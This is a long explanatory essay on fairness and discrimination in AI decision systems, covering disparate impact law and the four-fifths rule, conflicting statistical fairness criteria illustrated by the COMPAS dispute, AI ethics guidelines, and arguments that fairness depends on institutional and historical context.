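# How the social and historical setting of an AI system bears on fairness and discrimination

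## What fairness, discrimination and deployment context mean

Employers, courts, banks and hospitals use AI systems to rank job applicants, estimate who will reoffend or default on a loan, and pick out patients for extra care. Algorithmic fairness is the study of whether such systems disadvantage people unjustly because of the groups they belong to. It draws on statistics, computer science, law and philosophy, and borrows terms from each, which causes confusion. A lawyer who calls a hiring tool discriminatory and a statistician who calls it fair may both be right, because they are measuring different things.

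Much of the technical work treats fairness as a property of a system's outputs that an analyst can check from a table of predictions and results. Other work starts from the deployment context, meaning the history behind the data, the institution using the system, the staff who act on its outputs, the people affected, and the law and customs that apply. Both approaches need a common set of terms, and the legal terms are the oldest.

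### Direct and indirect discrimination

The law restricts unequal treatment based on protected characteristics, such as race, sex, age or disability. Direct discrimination, which US lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of such a characteristic. A company that turns away qualified women who apply to drive its garbage trucks discriminates directly. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces US federal law against job discrimination, sued the waste company Allied Services for allegedly doing this, and the case was settled in April 2026. Workforce data had shown one woman among roughly 50 employees over four years, according to an Associated Press story published by WGAU, *US civil rights agency drops 60-year-old requirement* (2026).

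Indirect discrimination occurs when a neutral rule disadvantages a protected group without adequate justification, even if no hostility is involved. The nearest US doctrine is disparate impact. For example, if a security firm hires only guards taller than 175 centimetres, the rule applies to everyone but excludes most women and far fewer men. Whether it is lawful depends on whether the work really requires that height. Software can easily discriminate in this way. Deleting the column for sex from the data rules out the crudest direct discrimination, but height, gaps in employment and choice of school still carry much of the same information.

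### The impact ratio and the four-fifths rule

The usual first measure of disparate impact is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest rate. If an employer interviews 60 of 100 male applicants and 42 of 100 female applicants, the ratio for women is 0.42 / 0.60, or 0.70.

In 1978 the EEOC and three other federal bodies adopted a benchmark for this number, the four-fifths rule, in their Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the text in the Code of Federal Regulations (EEOC, 2024), enforcement agencies generally regard a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The employer above fails this test. A low ratio calls for scrutiny but is not conclusive, since an employer may still justify the procedure by showing that it is a valid measure for the job.

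The guidelines also allow exceptions to the threshold in both directions. A ratio below 0.8 may mean little when the numbers are small. For example, if a firm hires 5 of 10 men and 3 of 10 women, the ratio is 0.6, but hiring one more woman would raise it to 0.8. A ratio above 0.8 may still count as adverse impact if the gap is significant in both statistical and practical terms, or if the employer's conduct has discouraged members of a group from applying, since people who never apply do not appear in the ratio. Recruitment can also lower the ratio. A drive to attract minority candidates may bring in an unusual pool of applicants, which the guidelines recognize as a possible innocent explanation for a large gap.

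The ratio can be computed for the whole selection process or for one part of it. Under the guidelines' "bottom line" provision, agencies look at the total selection process for a job, and if it shows no adverse impact, they usually do not examine the separate parts. A screening tool with a poor ratio could therefore go unexamined if later stages of the process offset its effect. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how the existing requirements of Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, may apply to selection tools that use AI.

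The rule lost most of its federal backing in 2026. In June, a Justice Department opinion concluded that the guidelines' framework was inconsistent with Title VII, and the Office of Personnel Management then removed references to the guidelines from the rules for federal staff, effective July 31, as the law firm NT Lakis reported. On December 8, the EEOC voted to rescind the guidelines. According to TrustList's *EEOC votes to rescind the Uniform Guidelines and the four-fifths rule*, the vote covers the four-fifths rule but leaves disparate-impact liability under Title VII in place. Before the vote, National Law Review reported a projected effective date of January 2027 and an EEOC statement that the change would not affect how other agencies apply the guidelines.

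At the same meeting, the commission dropped its requirement that larger employers report the race and sex of their workforce each year. The commissioners disagreed about what a disparity is evidence of. Andrea Lucas, who chairs the EEOC, said that such reporting encourages people to assume that any gap results from discrimination, and pushes companies towards illegal quotas. Kalpana Kotagal, the dissenting commissioner, replied that without the data the agency will find it harder to tell whether one worker's complaint belongs to a wider pattern, WGAU reported. Versions of this argument recur throughout the debate on algorithms.

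### Three statistical meanings of fairness

Statisticians usually define fairness for a system that predicts which people have some outcome and flags them. A group's base rate is the share of its members who actually have the outcome. Three families of fairness criteria dominate the literature.

Statistical parity, also called equal selection rates, requires the system to flag the same share of each group, even if their base rates differ. The impact ratio is then 1.0, its ideal value. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considered statistical parity well suited to hiring and admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

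A system has equal error rates when it makes each kind of mistake at the same rate in every group. The false positive rate is the share of people without the outcome whom the system wrongly flags. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of people with the outcome whom it correctly flags, and the false negative rate is the share of those people it misses.

Calibration requires that a given score correspond to the same observed frequency of the outcome in every group. If 30% of the men with a score of 3 default, then 30% of the women with a score of 3 must default too. An analyst can check this without knowing how the score will be used. *On (assessing) the fairness of risk score models* (2023) makes this point when it separates the fairness of a model from the justice of a decision. Predictive parity is a similar criterion that applies once someone has fixed a cut-off. It requires the positive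 predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged people who turn out to have the outcome, to be the same in every group.

Calibrated scores can still be discriminatory. *Fair and Unbiased Algorithmic Decision Making* (2019), a review of the field, describes how someone could manipulate a score to look calibrated by ignoring information about one group, and relates this to redlining, the old practice of denying credit to whole districts. For example, a lender could ignore income and repayment history and score applicants only by neighbourhood. If black and white residents of each neighbourhood default equally often, the scores are calibrated by race. But the lender would still refuse loans to reliable borrowers in poor districts, most of whom may be black.

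### Why the criteria conflict

An invented example shows the difficulty. A lender wants to predict defaults in two groups of 1,000 applicants, whose default rates are 50% and 20%. Its system performs equally well on both groups by two sensible measures. In each group, 80% of the people it flags default, and it flags 80% of those who default.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 |
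| Would default | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged | 500 | 200 |
| Flagged, and would default | 400 | 160 |
| Flagged, but would repay | 100 | 40 |
| All who would repay | 500 | 800 |
| False positive rate | 20% | 5% |

A reliable borrower in group A is four times as likely to be wrongly denied a loan as a reliable borrower in group B. If the lender approves everyone the system does not flag, the selection rates also differ, at 50% for group A and 80% for group B, which gives an impact ratio of 0.625.

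Nothing is wrong with the arithmetic, and no bug is hiding in the software. Write p for the base rate. The number of people correctly flagged is TPR × p × 1,000. For each of them there are (1 − PPV)/PPV people wrongly flagged, which follows from what PPV means. Dividing the wrongly flagged by everyone without the outcome, (1 − p) × 1,000 people, gives

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR

where FPR is the false positive rate. Chouldechova published this identity with the true positive rate written as one minus the false negative rate. For group A it gives 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20, and for group B 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.05. With PPV and TPR equal across the groups, only p/(1 − p) is left to vary, and so the false positive rates must differ whenever the base rates do. They coincide only if the system never flags anyone wrongly, in which case both are zero.

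Tuning the system shifts the inequality from one measure to another. Suppose the lender insists on a 5% false positive rate in group A and keeps PPV at 80%. Under the identity, the true positive rate in group A must then fall to 20%, so the system misses 400 of the 500 defaulters. The lender could instead equalise both error rates by letting wrong flags in group B rise from 40 to 160, but then only half the flags in group B would be correct. Chouldechova listed the options as unequal false negative rates, unequal false positive rates or unequal predictive values, and thought the last might be preferable in at least some cases. One way to implement that option is to set a different cut-off for each group, which comes close to direct discrimination when the groups are races.

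Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, reached a similar result for scores without any cut-off. If scores are calibrated in the strict sense that 30% of the people scored 0.3 have the outcome, then a group's average score equals its base rate p. Let x be the average score among people with the outcome and y the average among people without it. Then px + (1 − p)y = p, which rearranges to y/(1 − x) = p/(1 − p). Two groups with the same x and y must therefore have the same p, except when prediction is perfect (x = 1 and y = 0). Real systems that forecast human behaviour are far from perfect, so as long as base rates differ, somebody has to choose which criterion to give up. Philosophers disagree about which of them matters morally.

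### The COMPAS dispute

The conflict became public in 2016 through COMPAS, a commercial score developed by Northpointe that estimates a defendant's risk of reoffending on a scale of one to ten. Julia Angwin, Jeff Larson, Surya Mattu and Lauren Kirchner of ProPublica obtained scores from Broward County, Florida, and concluded in *Machine Bias* that the tool was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to have a high-risk score. Among those who did reoffend, black defendants were about half as likely as white defendants to have a low-risk score.

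Northpointe answered that COMPAS satisfied predictive parity, and a separate reply by Flores and colleagues found it calibrated. Chouldechova reanalysed the same records, covering 6,150 black and white defendants scored in 2013 and 2014, and confirmed both sides' numbers. COMPAS was approximately calibrated and satisfied predictive parity at any cut-off of 4 or higher, but its error rates differed between black and white defendants at every cut-off. Some critics had called ProPublica's cut-off of 4 too low and preferred 7, but a large imbalance in error rates remained at 7.

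Different base rates account for much of the gap in false positive rates. In the data, 51% of black defendants reoffended within two years, compared with 39% of white defendants. If everything else in the identity is equal, this difference makes the false positive rate for black defendants about 1.6 times as high. The observed gap was wider mainly because the score also flagged a larger share of reoffenders among black defendants than among white defendants. Equalising the false positive rates while holding predictive value at the white defendants' level would have missed around 70% of the black defendants who reoffended.

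The identity shows that some imbalance was unavoidable given predictive parity. It does not establish that predictive parity was the right requirement, or that COMPAS was fair. Differences in criminal record did not fully explain the gap either. After Chouldechova adjusted for age, sex, prior offences and the severity of the charge, the odds of a high-risk score among people who did not reoffend were still 1.72 times as high for black defendants, down from 2.6 times before adjustment.

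The 51% and 39% figures are also problematic because they count only the reoffending that the authorities detected. Detected reoffending is a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one of interest. Chouldechova cited FBI figures showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes, so some people recorded as not reoffending surely did. If police catch offenders in one group more often than in another, the base rates, error rates and calibration check are all wrong, and no one could detect this from the dataset alone.

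### The parts of deployment context

That last difficulty comes from the history behind the data, the first of the five parts of deployment context. Past decisions about whom to police, hire or treat determine which records exist and what counts as success or failure in them. These decisions affect the data used to build a model and also the data used to test it, because both usually come from the same source.

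The deployment context also includes the deployer, the organisation that uses a system, as distinct from the vendor that builds or sells it. The deployer typically decides where to put the cut-off and what happens to people above it. Chouldechova analysed a simple rule that gives high-risk defendants the maximum penalty and everyone else the minimum. Under this rule, among people who do not reoffend, the average difference in penalty between two groups equals the penalty range multiplied by the difference in false positive rates. If the rates are 20% and 5% and the range is twelve months, the group with the higher rate serves 1.8 months more on average. Other deployers use risk scores to decide who receives help in staying out of trouble. A false positive then gives someone a service they did not strictly need, so the same gap in error rates does a different kind of harm, if any.

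An AI system's effect depends partly on how staff use its output. A judge or recruiter may follow a score, ignore it, or follow it only in some cases. If judges overruled high risk scores more readily for white defendants than for black ones, sentences would differ by race even if the score had the same error rates for both groups.

The people affected by a system also shape its results. Their circumstances determine the base rates, and they change their behavior in response to the system. For example, applicants who expect a rejection stop applying, and others learn which words get a CV through.

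Law and custom limit how AI systems are used. Statutes in Pennsylvania and Virginia permit risk scores in sentencing if the sentence stays within accepted guidelines, and a narrower sentencing range directly reduces the 1.8 months. The law can also change while the software stays the same. An employer whose screening tool has an impact ratio of 0.75 faced a different legal risk before the EEOC's vote than it will once the rescission takes effect.

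A sociotechnical system is a technology together with the people and institutions that make it work. Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's *Bias in Computer Systems* (1996), an early and still useful account of how bias enters such systems, divides bias by origin.

Preexisting bias comes from institutions, practices and attitudes that existed before the system. For example, a firm that has mostly promoted men trains a model on its promotion records, and the model ranks men higher.

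Technical bias arises from a system's design, from hardware limits or from the difficulty of expressing human matters in code. For example, a database might list possible recipients for a donated organ alphabetically over several screens. If hurried staff choose from the first screen, patients named Young wait longer than patients named Adams, even though nobody is prejudiced against them.

Emergent bias appears only in use, when the population, the users or the state of knowledge no longer match what the designers assumed. For example, a city might build a benefits kiosk for residents who read the national language, and ten years later a third of the people in the queue cannot read it. The vendor could have tested the kiosk thoroughly on the original residents and found nothing wrong. If the city then plans its services from the kiosk's records, it will see little demand from the people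 who could not use the kiosk.

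## How AI ethics guidance treats fairness

Governments, companies and international bodies have published hundreds of documents on how to use AI ethically, most of them voluntary. These documents are good evidence of what institutions are willing to ask for in public, but not of how AI systems behave. Most call for fairness, but their authors mean different things by it, and some pay more attention than others to the context in which a system is used.

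### Counts of the principles

*The global landscape of AI ethics guidelines* (Jobin, Ienca and Vayena, 2019) is the best-known count of the principles in such guidelines. Jobin and colleagues searched for guidelines from companies, public bodies and other organisations, leaving out academic papers and legal sources, and found 84 documents, 88% of them released after 2016. They coded each document for the principles in it and found justice or fairness in 68, second only to transparency, which was in 73. No principle appeared in all 84.

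The figure of 68 overstates the agreement because the category is very broad. Its codes include consistency, equality, diversity, accessibility, redress and the distribution of benefits. A software firm that promises to clean its training data and a union that demands a right of appeal against automated dismissals would both count as naming fairness. Companies referred to discrimination much less often than to fairness or bias. This matters because a firm can treat bias as an engineering fault, whereas people can sue over discrimination. Public bodies put more weight than others on AI's effect on jobs.

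The proposed remedies varied just as much. Some organisations wanted technical standards, and others wanted stronger rights of appeal, government action or a more diverse workforce. Data protection offices tended to favour testing and audits. Some remedies also conflict. Jobin and colleagues pointed out that collecting larger and more varied datasets, which is often proposed to reduce bias, is hard to reconcile with giving people more control over their data. For example, an employer who wants to know whether a screening tool rejects disabled applicants must first find out which applicants are disabled.

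The United States and the United Kingdom accounted for 34 of the 84 documents, and no African or South American country had issued one of its own. Later reviews covered more documents but did not find much more agreement. Ienca and Vayena extended the count to 116 for the Council of Europe (2020) and found no principle common to all the documents and sharp disagreement over what to do in practice. *Worldwide AI Ethics* (2022) covers 200 documents.

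### Fairness in four influential documents

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) was the first intergovernmental standard on AI. The OECD's members are mostly rich countries, but 47 jurisdictions, including the European Union, have endorsed the principles, according to the OECD's *Evolving with innovation*. The Recommendation lists fairness among the values that the builders and operators of AI should respect, alongside non-discrimination, equality, diversity and social justice. It neither defines fairness nor explains how it differs from the other values. It calls for safeguards "appropriate to the context" and says organisations should manage the risk of "harmful bias", but it does not mention past discrimination. The 2024 revision dealt with disinformation, misuse, the safe shutdown of systems and the environment, among other things, but fairness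 was not one of its stated aims.

UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, is far more concerned with who benefits. Its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), which its General Conference adopted in November 2021, links fairness to access for different age and language groups, disabled people, rural areas and poorer countries. A welfare benefits kiosk that a third of its users could not read would fail this test even if all its answers were correct. UNESCO also wants developers and deployers to make "all reasonable efforts" to avoid reinforcing or perpetuating discrimination, which at least implies that some discrimination predates the system. When principles conflict, it calls for assessing the particular setting, usually with the people concerned. It also says public authorities should ask whether AI is appropriate for a task before they choose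 a method.

An independent expert group set up by the European Commission wrote the *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). One of the guidelines' seven requirements is "diversity, non-discrimination and fairness", under which developers should avoid unfair bias, make systems accessible to disabled people and involve those affected throughout a system's life. According to *European Commission’s Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2019), a reader's notes on the guidelines, the group distinguished a substantive side of fairness, which includes non-discrimination, from a procedural side, which is people's ability to contest a decision and obtain redress.

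The European guidelines treat history mainly as a defect in the data. In a passage that PANELFIT's *Ethical principles* restates, the group warned that datasets may contain "inadvertent historic bias" and advised developers to remove identifiable, discriminatory bias during collection where possible. Removal will not always work. If a bank closed its branches in poor districts twenty years ago, for example, its records will include few loans from those districts to learn from, a gap that developers cannot fix by deleting false entries.

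In *Towards a Standard for Identifying and Managing Bias in Artificial Intelligence*, a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Schwartz, Vassilev and colleagues (2022) treat this kind of history as a source of bias in its own right. They distinguish systemic, statistical and human bias. Systemic bias comes from the workings of institutions and society, and can do harm without anyone intending it. Statistical bias is a systematic rather than random error in a result. Human bias comes from how people think and judge. In the bank's case, the closed branches are a systemic bias, and the thin data from those districts cause a statistical bias. A loan officer who accepts a low score because it matches a hunch adds human bias.

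In a NIST report, Schwartz and colleagues thought that efforts to reduce bias had concentrated on datasets and algorithms and overlooked human and systemic sources. NIST said that a core message of the report was the need to look more widely for the causes of bias. The researchers did not expect to eliminate bias, because they thought zero risk was unattainable, and they considered some biases useful, such as an online shop's guess at what a customer will like.

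These differences affect how much work a deployer has to do. A bank that follows only the OECD could call its system fair after almost any amount of review, while one that follows Schwartz and colleagues has to examine where its branches are and how its loan officers make decisions, as well as its model.

### The Turing workbook and its minimum standard

*AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023), a workbook from the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science and AI, gives UK civil servants much more detailed advice. It says that people disagree about what fairness means and that fairness comes up in too many settings for a single definition. According to the workbook, there is more agreement on a core of equality and non-discrimination, which it bases on the equal moral worth of all people. On this view, discrimination is wrong when a decision or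 a social structure fails to respect that equal standing.

Their minimum standard is "discriminatory non-harm", which directs people who build, buy or use an AI system not to cause harm through direct discrimination, indirect discrimination or harassment linked to a protected characteristic. Their example of harassment is a hypothetical public-service chatbot that produces racist and sexist replies when customers enter certain names. The standard also covers unfair disadvantage based on socioeconomic status, which is not a protected characteristic under the UK's Equality Act. It applies to biomedical data too, since a diagnostic model may perform poorly for groups barely represented in the data.

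This minimum standard also requires buyers to ensure that vendors can demonstrate how they dealt with bias, both in the development process and in the system's outputs. It is demanding because Leslie and colleagues extend it to the economic, legal and cultural structures around a project, which no procurement officer can vouch for.

### Six kinds of fairness in one public service

To make the standard usable, Leslie and colleagues divide fairness into six kinds, according to where problems arise. In an invented example, a council owns 20,000 homes and can inspect 2,000 of them a year for damp and mould. It buys a system that scores every home, and inspectors visit those with the highest scores.

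**Application fairness** concerns a system's purpose and the decision to use it. The purpose must be acceptable to the people affected. Leslie and colleagues give the example of live facial recognition at public events, which people from heavily policed communities may reject even if it improves security. Tenants might welcome damp scores that speed up repairs but object on learning that the council also uses them to look for overcrowded flats. A system's output can also narrow the choices that staff consider. In children's social care, a risk score may lead a social worker to focus on whether to remove a child rather than on how to support the family. Similarly, damp scores for individual flats may lead the council to treat one wall at a time in a block that needs new ventilation.

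**Data fairness** requires data that are representative, sufficient in quantity, accurately measured, recent and relevant. The council's repair records start with a phone call, so if tenants who speak little English rarely call, their damp homes will be recorded as dry. Some past inspectors may also have blamed mould on how a family cooked or dried its washing, and recorded no defect. The system would learn to reproduce these judgments. Inspecting a random sample of homes would help, but adding more records of the same kind would not.

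**Model design and development fairness** covers the choices that turn a policy aim into a working model. The vendor cannot measure the severity of damp directly in 20,000 homes, so it might use past repair costs as a proxy. Blocks where the council kept postponing repairs would then appear to have little damp. The choice between models also affects fairness. Suppose 1,000 homes have serious damp, including 200 whose tenants speak little English. Model A finds 700 of the other 800 homes but only 100 of these 200, for a total of 800. Model B finds 620 and 150, for a total of 770. Model A therefore finds 30 more damp homes overall but misses 50 more among the tenants least likely to complain. A vendor who reports only the total will recommend model A. Leslie and colleagues would have the technical staff consult the rest of the team, and the tenants where possible, before making that trade.

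For **metric-based fairness**, the workbook includes criteria for groups, such as statistical parity and equal error rates, and two criteria for individuals. Individual fairness requires similar results for people with similar relevant qualifications, so somebody has to decide what counts as similar. The council might find this difficult with household size, because more residents produce more moisture, but household size may also differ between ethnic groups. Counterfactual fairness requires that the decision about a person would have been the same if they had belonged to a different group.

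The council might prefer equal true positive rates, because missing a damp home does the most harm. Model B comes close, finding 75% of the damp homes whose tenants speak little English and 77.5% of the others. If damp is more common in one group's homes, the council cannot also equalise false positive rates and predictive values, for the same reason as the lender with unequal default rates. The council also needs to know which tenants speak little English. Leslie and colleagues warn that data on group membership are often missing or unreliable, and that these metrics are hard to apply to combinations of characteristics, such as race and sex together.

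**System implementation fairness** depends on how staff use the system. An inspector who trusts the system too much may walk past a visibly damp flat because its score is low, which the workbook calls overreliance. Overcompliance means abandoning a correct judgment because the system's output contradicts it. In one of the workbook's illustrative cases, doctors screening for Alzheimer's disease override their own sound assessments after a model misreads unfamiliar accents and speaking styles. Other staff distrust the software and ignore its good advice. The cases are teaching material and don't show how common these errors are. The recommended training covers the limits of statistical prediction and the need to consider each person's circumstances. A score might not reflect a tenant's asthma, which could make a visit urgent.

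**Ecosystem fairness** concerns the economic, legal, cultural and political structures around the project. For example, there might be only two firms selling damp-scoring systems, both designed for private landlords with newer buildings. Cuts to the repair budget might also mean that even a perfect ranking would leave thousands of homes damp. Leslie and colleagues want to transform unjust structures like these. That is a political programme, and the council's project team can do little beyond reporting the problems to councillors.

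### The fairness position statement

Because fairness metrics conflict, Leslie and colleagues ask each team to publish a fairness position statement. It explains in plain language which metrics the team chose and why, so that everyone affected can review the choice. The council might write that it aims to find the same share of seriously damp homes whatever language the tenant speaks, because missing one could make a child ill. It could add that inspectors will therefore visit more dry homes in some blocks than in others. This would give a tenants' association something specific to dispute, which a general commitment to fairness would not.

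However, the statement covers only the metrics. The council could publish an exemplary statement for a system trained on complaint records, and the calculation would still leave out the damp homes of tenants who never call. The workbook addresses such problems with a bias self-assessment, which the team starts during planning and revisits at later stages. Team members study a list of known biases, note which ones could affect their project and write down what they will do about them. This may reveal the gap in the records if someone on the team knows how tenants behave. But the team is checking its own work, and the need to deliver the system may make it less thorough.

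### The charge of vagueness

Critics of AI ethics guidance object that its principles are too vague to follow and that nobody enforces them. *Worldwide AI Ethics* reviewed 200 documents and judged most of them superficial, generic and non-binding. Jobin and colleagues had already found it unclear which principles should take priority, who should enforce them and how an organisation could comply. They also noted a suspicion that companies favour voluntary ethics because it turns a social problem into a technical one or keeps regulation away. AlgorithmWatch's *‘Trustworthy AI’ is not an appropriate framework* (2019), written with members of a Swiss research task force, rejected the central concept of the European expert group's draft.

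In AI ethics guidance, vagueness and unenforceability are separate problems. If a parliament made UNESCO's "all reasonable efforts" law, a judge would still have to work out what the council owed its tenants. A fairness position statement is specific enough to check, but the workbook gives no one the power to make a team publish one. Schwartz and colleagues state that their report sets no legal standard and provides no legal defence, so a deployer could follow all of it and still lose a discrimination case.

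Defenders of principles can reply that the documents work indirectly, through purchasing, audits and law. The case is easiest to make for purchasing. UNESCO wants governments that acquire AI for policing, welfare, employment or health care to provide for independent monitoring of its social and economic effects. A council could go further and copy the Turing workbook's requirements for vendors into its contract. The vendor would then be legally obliged to show how it dealt with bias, even though the workbook is voluntary.

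In 2020, the European expert group turned its requirements into a checklist that developers and deployers can use to assess themselves. UNESCO's proposed impact assessments include external review, which is a stronger safeguard than self-assessment. Auditors still need a specific standard to compare a system with. They can check whether the council published its chosen metric and met it, but they cannot measure "fairness" without such a metric.

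Ethics guidance is also connected to law. Smuha (2019), who had coordinated the expert group, described the EU guidelines in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* as part of a continuing process towards a governance framework. The EU AI Act, which is binding law, later recalled the group's seven principles in its preamble. In the UK, the equality and data protection regulators each wrote a passage of the Turing workbook explaining the existing legal duties of organisations that use AI.

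There is further evidence that guidance influences other guidance. Jobin and colleagues worried that the dominance of rich countries would lead to the neglect of "local knowledge, cultural pluralism and global fairness", and UNESCO's preamble contains nearly the same words. A 2024 report to the OECD's governing council called the organisation's principles a significant reference for national policy, although the OECD was assessing its own work. These examples show only that guidance influences texts. To show an effect on people, defenders of the guidance would need cases in which a vendor lost a contract over bias, or a tenant got a repair that the old system would have missed.

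The more general documents have also lasted. The OECD's 2026 copy of its recommendation lists no revision after May 2024, and Schwartz and colleagues' report was still on NIST's website in May 2026. By contrast, a regulator has voted to rescind the four-fifths rule, which gives employers a specific number to meet.

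## The argument that fairness depends on the setting, and the replies

Much guidance on AI ethics assumes that a deployer can choose a fairness metric and check a system against it. Many scholars object that no metric calculated from a tool's outputs can show whether an institution treats people fairly. Some point to the staff and institutions around the tool, others to the injustice that shaped the data. Their opponents reply that parity between groups is often the wrong goal, or that the alternative to an imperfect algorithm is a human whose reasons nobody can inspect.

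### Fairness as a property of institutions

Computer scientists learn to treat a system as a black box, described by its inputs and outputs, so that they can reuse it without thinking about its surroundings. Selbst, boyd and colleagues (2019) argued in *Fairness and Abstraction in Sociotechnical Systems* that this habit, known as abstraction, fails for fairness because fairness and justice are properties of social and legal systems, such as employment and criminal justice, and not of the tools inside them. They therefore considered it a category error to call a tool fair on its own. They described five mistakes that result from abstraction, which they called traps.

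The framing trap is the mistake of leaving out part of the system that the fairness standard is meant to cover. Before trial, a US judge decides whether to release a defendant, set bail or order detention, and many courts give the judge a risk score. A vendor may promise that if the court detains everyone above a given score, the detention rates of black and white defendants will barely differ. But Selbst and colleagues point out that judges follow scores inconsistently and some depart from them in biased ways.

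Suppose a tool scores 1,000 black and 1,000 white defendants from one to ten and gives 300 of each group a score of 7 or above, the recommended cut-off for detention. If judges always followed the cut-off, they would detain 30% of each group, and the vendor's promise of equal rates would hold. But Judge Smith finds the tool too harsh and detains only people who score 9 or 10, whatever their race. If 120 of the black defendants and 60 of the white defendants score that high, the detention rates are 12% for black defendants and 6% for white defendants. Judge Jones keeps the cut-off at 7 but releases 30 of the 300 high-scoring black defendants and 120 of the 300 high-scoring white defendants, so her detention rates are 27% and 18%.

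Designers can fall into the portability trap when they move a tool from one setting to another. Programmers value code that works anywhere, and a program can treat predicting who will default, reoffend or do a job badly as the same kind of task. But every fairness method rests on assumptions about its setting. One designer may assume that the recorded data are close to the truth, while another assumes that all groups are about equally able and that any gap in the data is an error. Assuming that groups are equal might suit a hiring test but not a hospital, where age groups really do differ in their rates of heart disease. Social expectations also vary between settings. The textbook page *Science and Technology Studies* gives the example of a chatbot whose snarky replies may amuse people on a gaming platform but offend people applying for a loan.

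The formalism trap is to suppose that a formula can capture the whole meaning of fairness. Because the metrics are incompatible, someone has to choose between them on non-mathematical grounds. In CV screening, wrongly rejecting a candidate ends her chances, while wrongly passing one means the employer holds an unnecessary interview. In a bail court, wrongly flagging a defendant keeps that person in jail. Fairness also depends partly on procedure. A company breaks the law if it fires a worker because of her race, but generally not if it fires her for persistent lateness, though the outcome is identical. The four-fifths rule does not define disparate impact, since a court may also ask whether a less discriminatory test would work as well. People also contest the meaning of discrimination through politics, so programmers take a side when they write one definition into code.

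The ripple effect trap is to overlook how a tool changes the setting where it is used. The COMPAS questionnaire asked defendants how many of their friends had been arrested. A defendant who guesses the purpose of the question may lie, and a model fitted to honest answers will then misestimate his risk. A tool can also shift priorities. Criminal law recognises at least seven reasons for punishment, including rehabilitation, deterrence and retribution, but a risk score measures only the danger of releasing someone. A judge who sees the score on every file may come to give it more weight than the other reasons.

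The solutionism trap is to assume that the answer must be technical. A county that wants fewer people in jail before trial could commission a risk score, or it could release everyone charged with a non-violent offence by default and need no score for them. A designer who starts from the score never compares these options, so Selbst and colleagues suggest working through the traps in reverse, beginning with whether to build anything. Dutch welfare may be a case for not building, because eligibility depends on facts that are hard to measure, such as a person's living situation, and the law allows exceptions for compelling personal circumstances that nobody can list in advance.

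The example of the two judges shows that equal outputs do not guarantee equal treatment, but not that a tool cannot be unfair. If the software had flagged 300 black defendants and only 150 equally dangerous white ones, a judge who followed it would have passed the disparity on, and it would be natural to blame the software. When the flags are equal, an investigator can tell that the gap arose in the courtroom. So the category-error claim seems too strong, though the example still supports the weaker claim that a fairness guarantee covers only the parts of the system that somebody has modelled.

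Selbst and colleagues concede much of this in practice. They call most papers in the field excellent on their own terms. They do not reject mathematical definitions, and they accept that modelling everyone around a tool would destroy the benefits of abstraction. They ask designers to include at least one social element, such as the judge's decision, and to state the limits of any guarantee. Some technical work now goes further. In *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, Ferrara (2026) treats fairness in networks and rankings as a property of the whole system of interactions. For example, a route planner might speed up a city's traffic while diverting every passer-by from one district's shops, and nobody could see this from any single recommendation.

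### Compounding past injustice

The legal scholar Deborah Hellman does not think that following the rules faithfully is enough for fairness, because she starts from what happened to people before they were scored. *Big Data and Compounding Injustice* (Hellman 2020) distinguishes two ways in which injustice gets into data. It can make the data false, as when sexist managers underrate women and a hiring model learns from their reviews. It can also cause the facts that the data correctly record, as when unjustly funded schools leave their pupils with fewer skills. Better measurement would correct the managers' reviews but would not remove the injustice to the pupils, who really do have fewer skills.

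Hellman argues that if an action will compound a prior injustice, that is a moral reason against it. To compound an injustice, someone must both worsen the harm and take the injustice, or its immediate effects, as a reason for acting. Her clearest case is Amy, a victim of domestic abuse. Abuse victims are more likely to die in the coming year, so a life insurer who prices accurately will charge Amy more, and the abuse will also cost her money. In another case, an employer turns down Aliyah because her underfunded school left her without the right skills. The employer acts on an effect of the injustice rather than the injustice itself, but Hellman thinks this is enough to compound it, because employers choose their criteria.

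Machine learning does not easily avoid the problem. Darnell earns little because employers have discriminated against him. A lender who knows that using income disadvantages black applicants replaces it with credit history, health and marital status, which an algorithm has found to predict repayment. But discrimination may have hurt Darnell on all three. Hellman thinks better tools might find predictors less affected by past discrimination, but only if developers deliberately search for them.

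The idea has a precedent in US law. Hellman's *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2017) describes a 1969 case in which a federal appeals court prohibited a seniority system that effectively kept black workers out of a company's better-paid jobs. The court reasoned that an employer whose seniority system carries past discrimination into the present is still discriminating, unless safety and efficiency require the system.

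Other reasons can outweigh the principle. For example, a person may leave an abusive partner even if someone once abused that partner. Hellman accepts that in hiring and lending the principle may help only candidates who fall just short of qualifying. She also recognizes that a single insurer who charged Amy the ordinary rate might lose customers to its rivals, so a law binding all insurers may be necessary.

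Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, agrees that accurate decisions can be wrong but rejects Hellman's explanation. Suppose a parole board uses a personality test that predicts violence, and a prisoner does badly on it because childhood abuse shaped his personality. The board would care about the same trait in a world without child abuse. Eidelson thinks it owes this prisoner only what it owes anyone as dangerous, as badly off and as responsible for their situation. He suggests that Amy's case feels different because an insurer who uses abuse to set prices seems to accept the abuse. Hellman replied that their intuitions may simply differ. If Eidelson is right, her principle hardly applies to most algorithms, because most predictors resemble the personality test more than a record of abuse.

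Eidelson's own objection concerns future effects. When skills and income are correlated with race, employers use race to guess at skill. People who expect rejection then invest less in their skills, which confirms the guess. Choosing the best-qualified applicants reproduces the pattern even if every judgment is correct, and the pattern would do as much harm if it had come about innocently.

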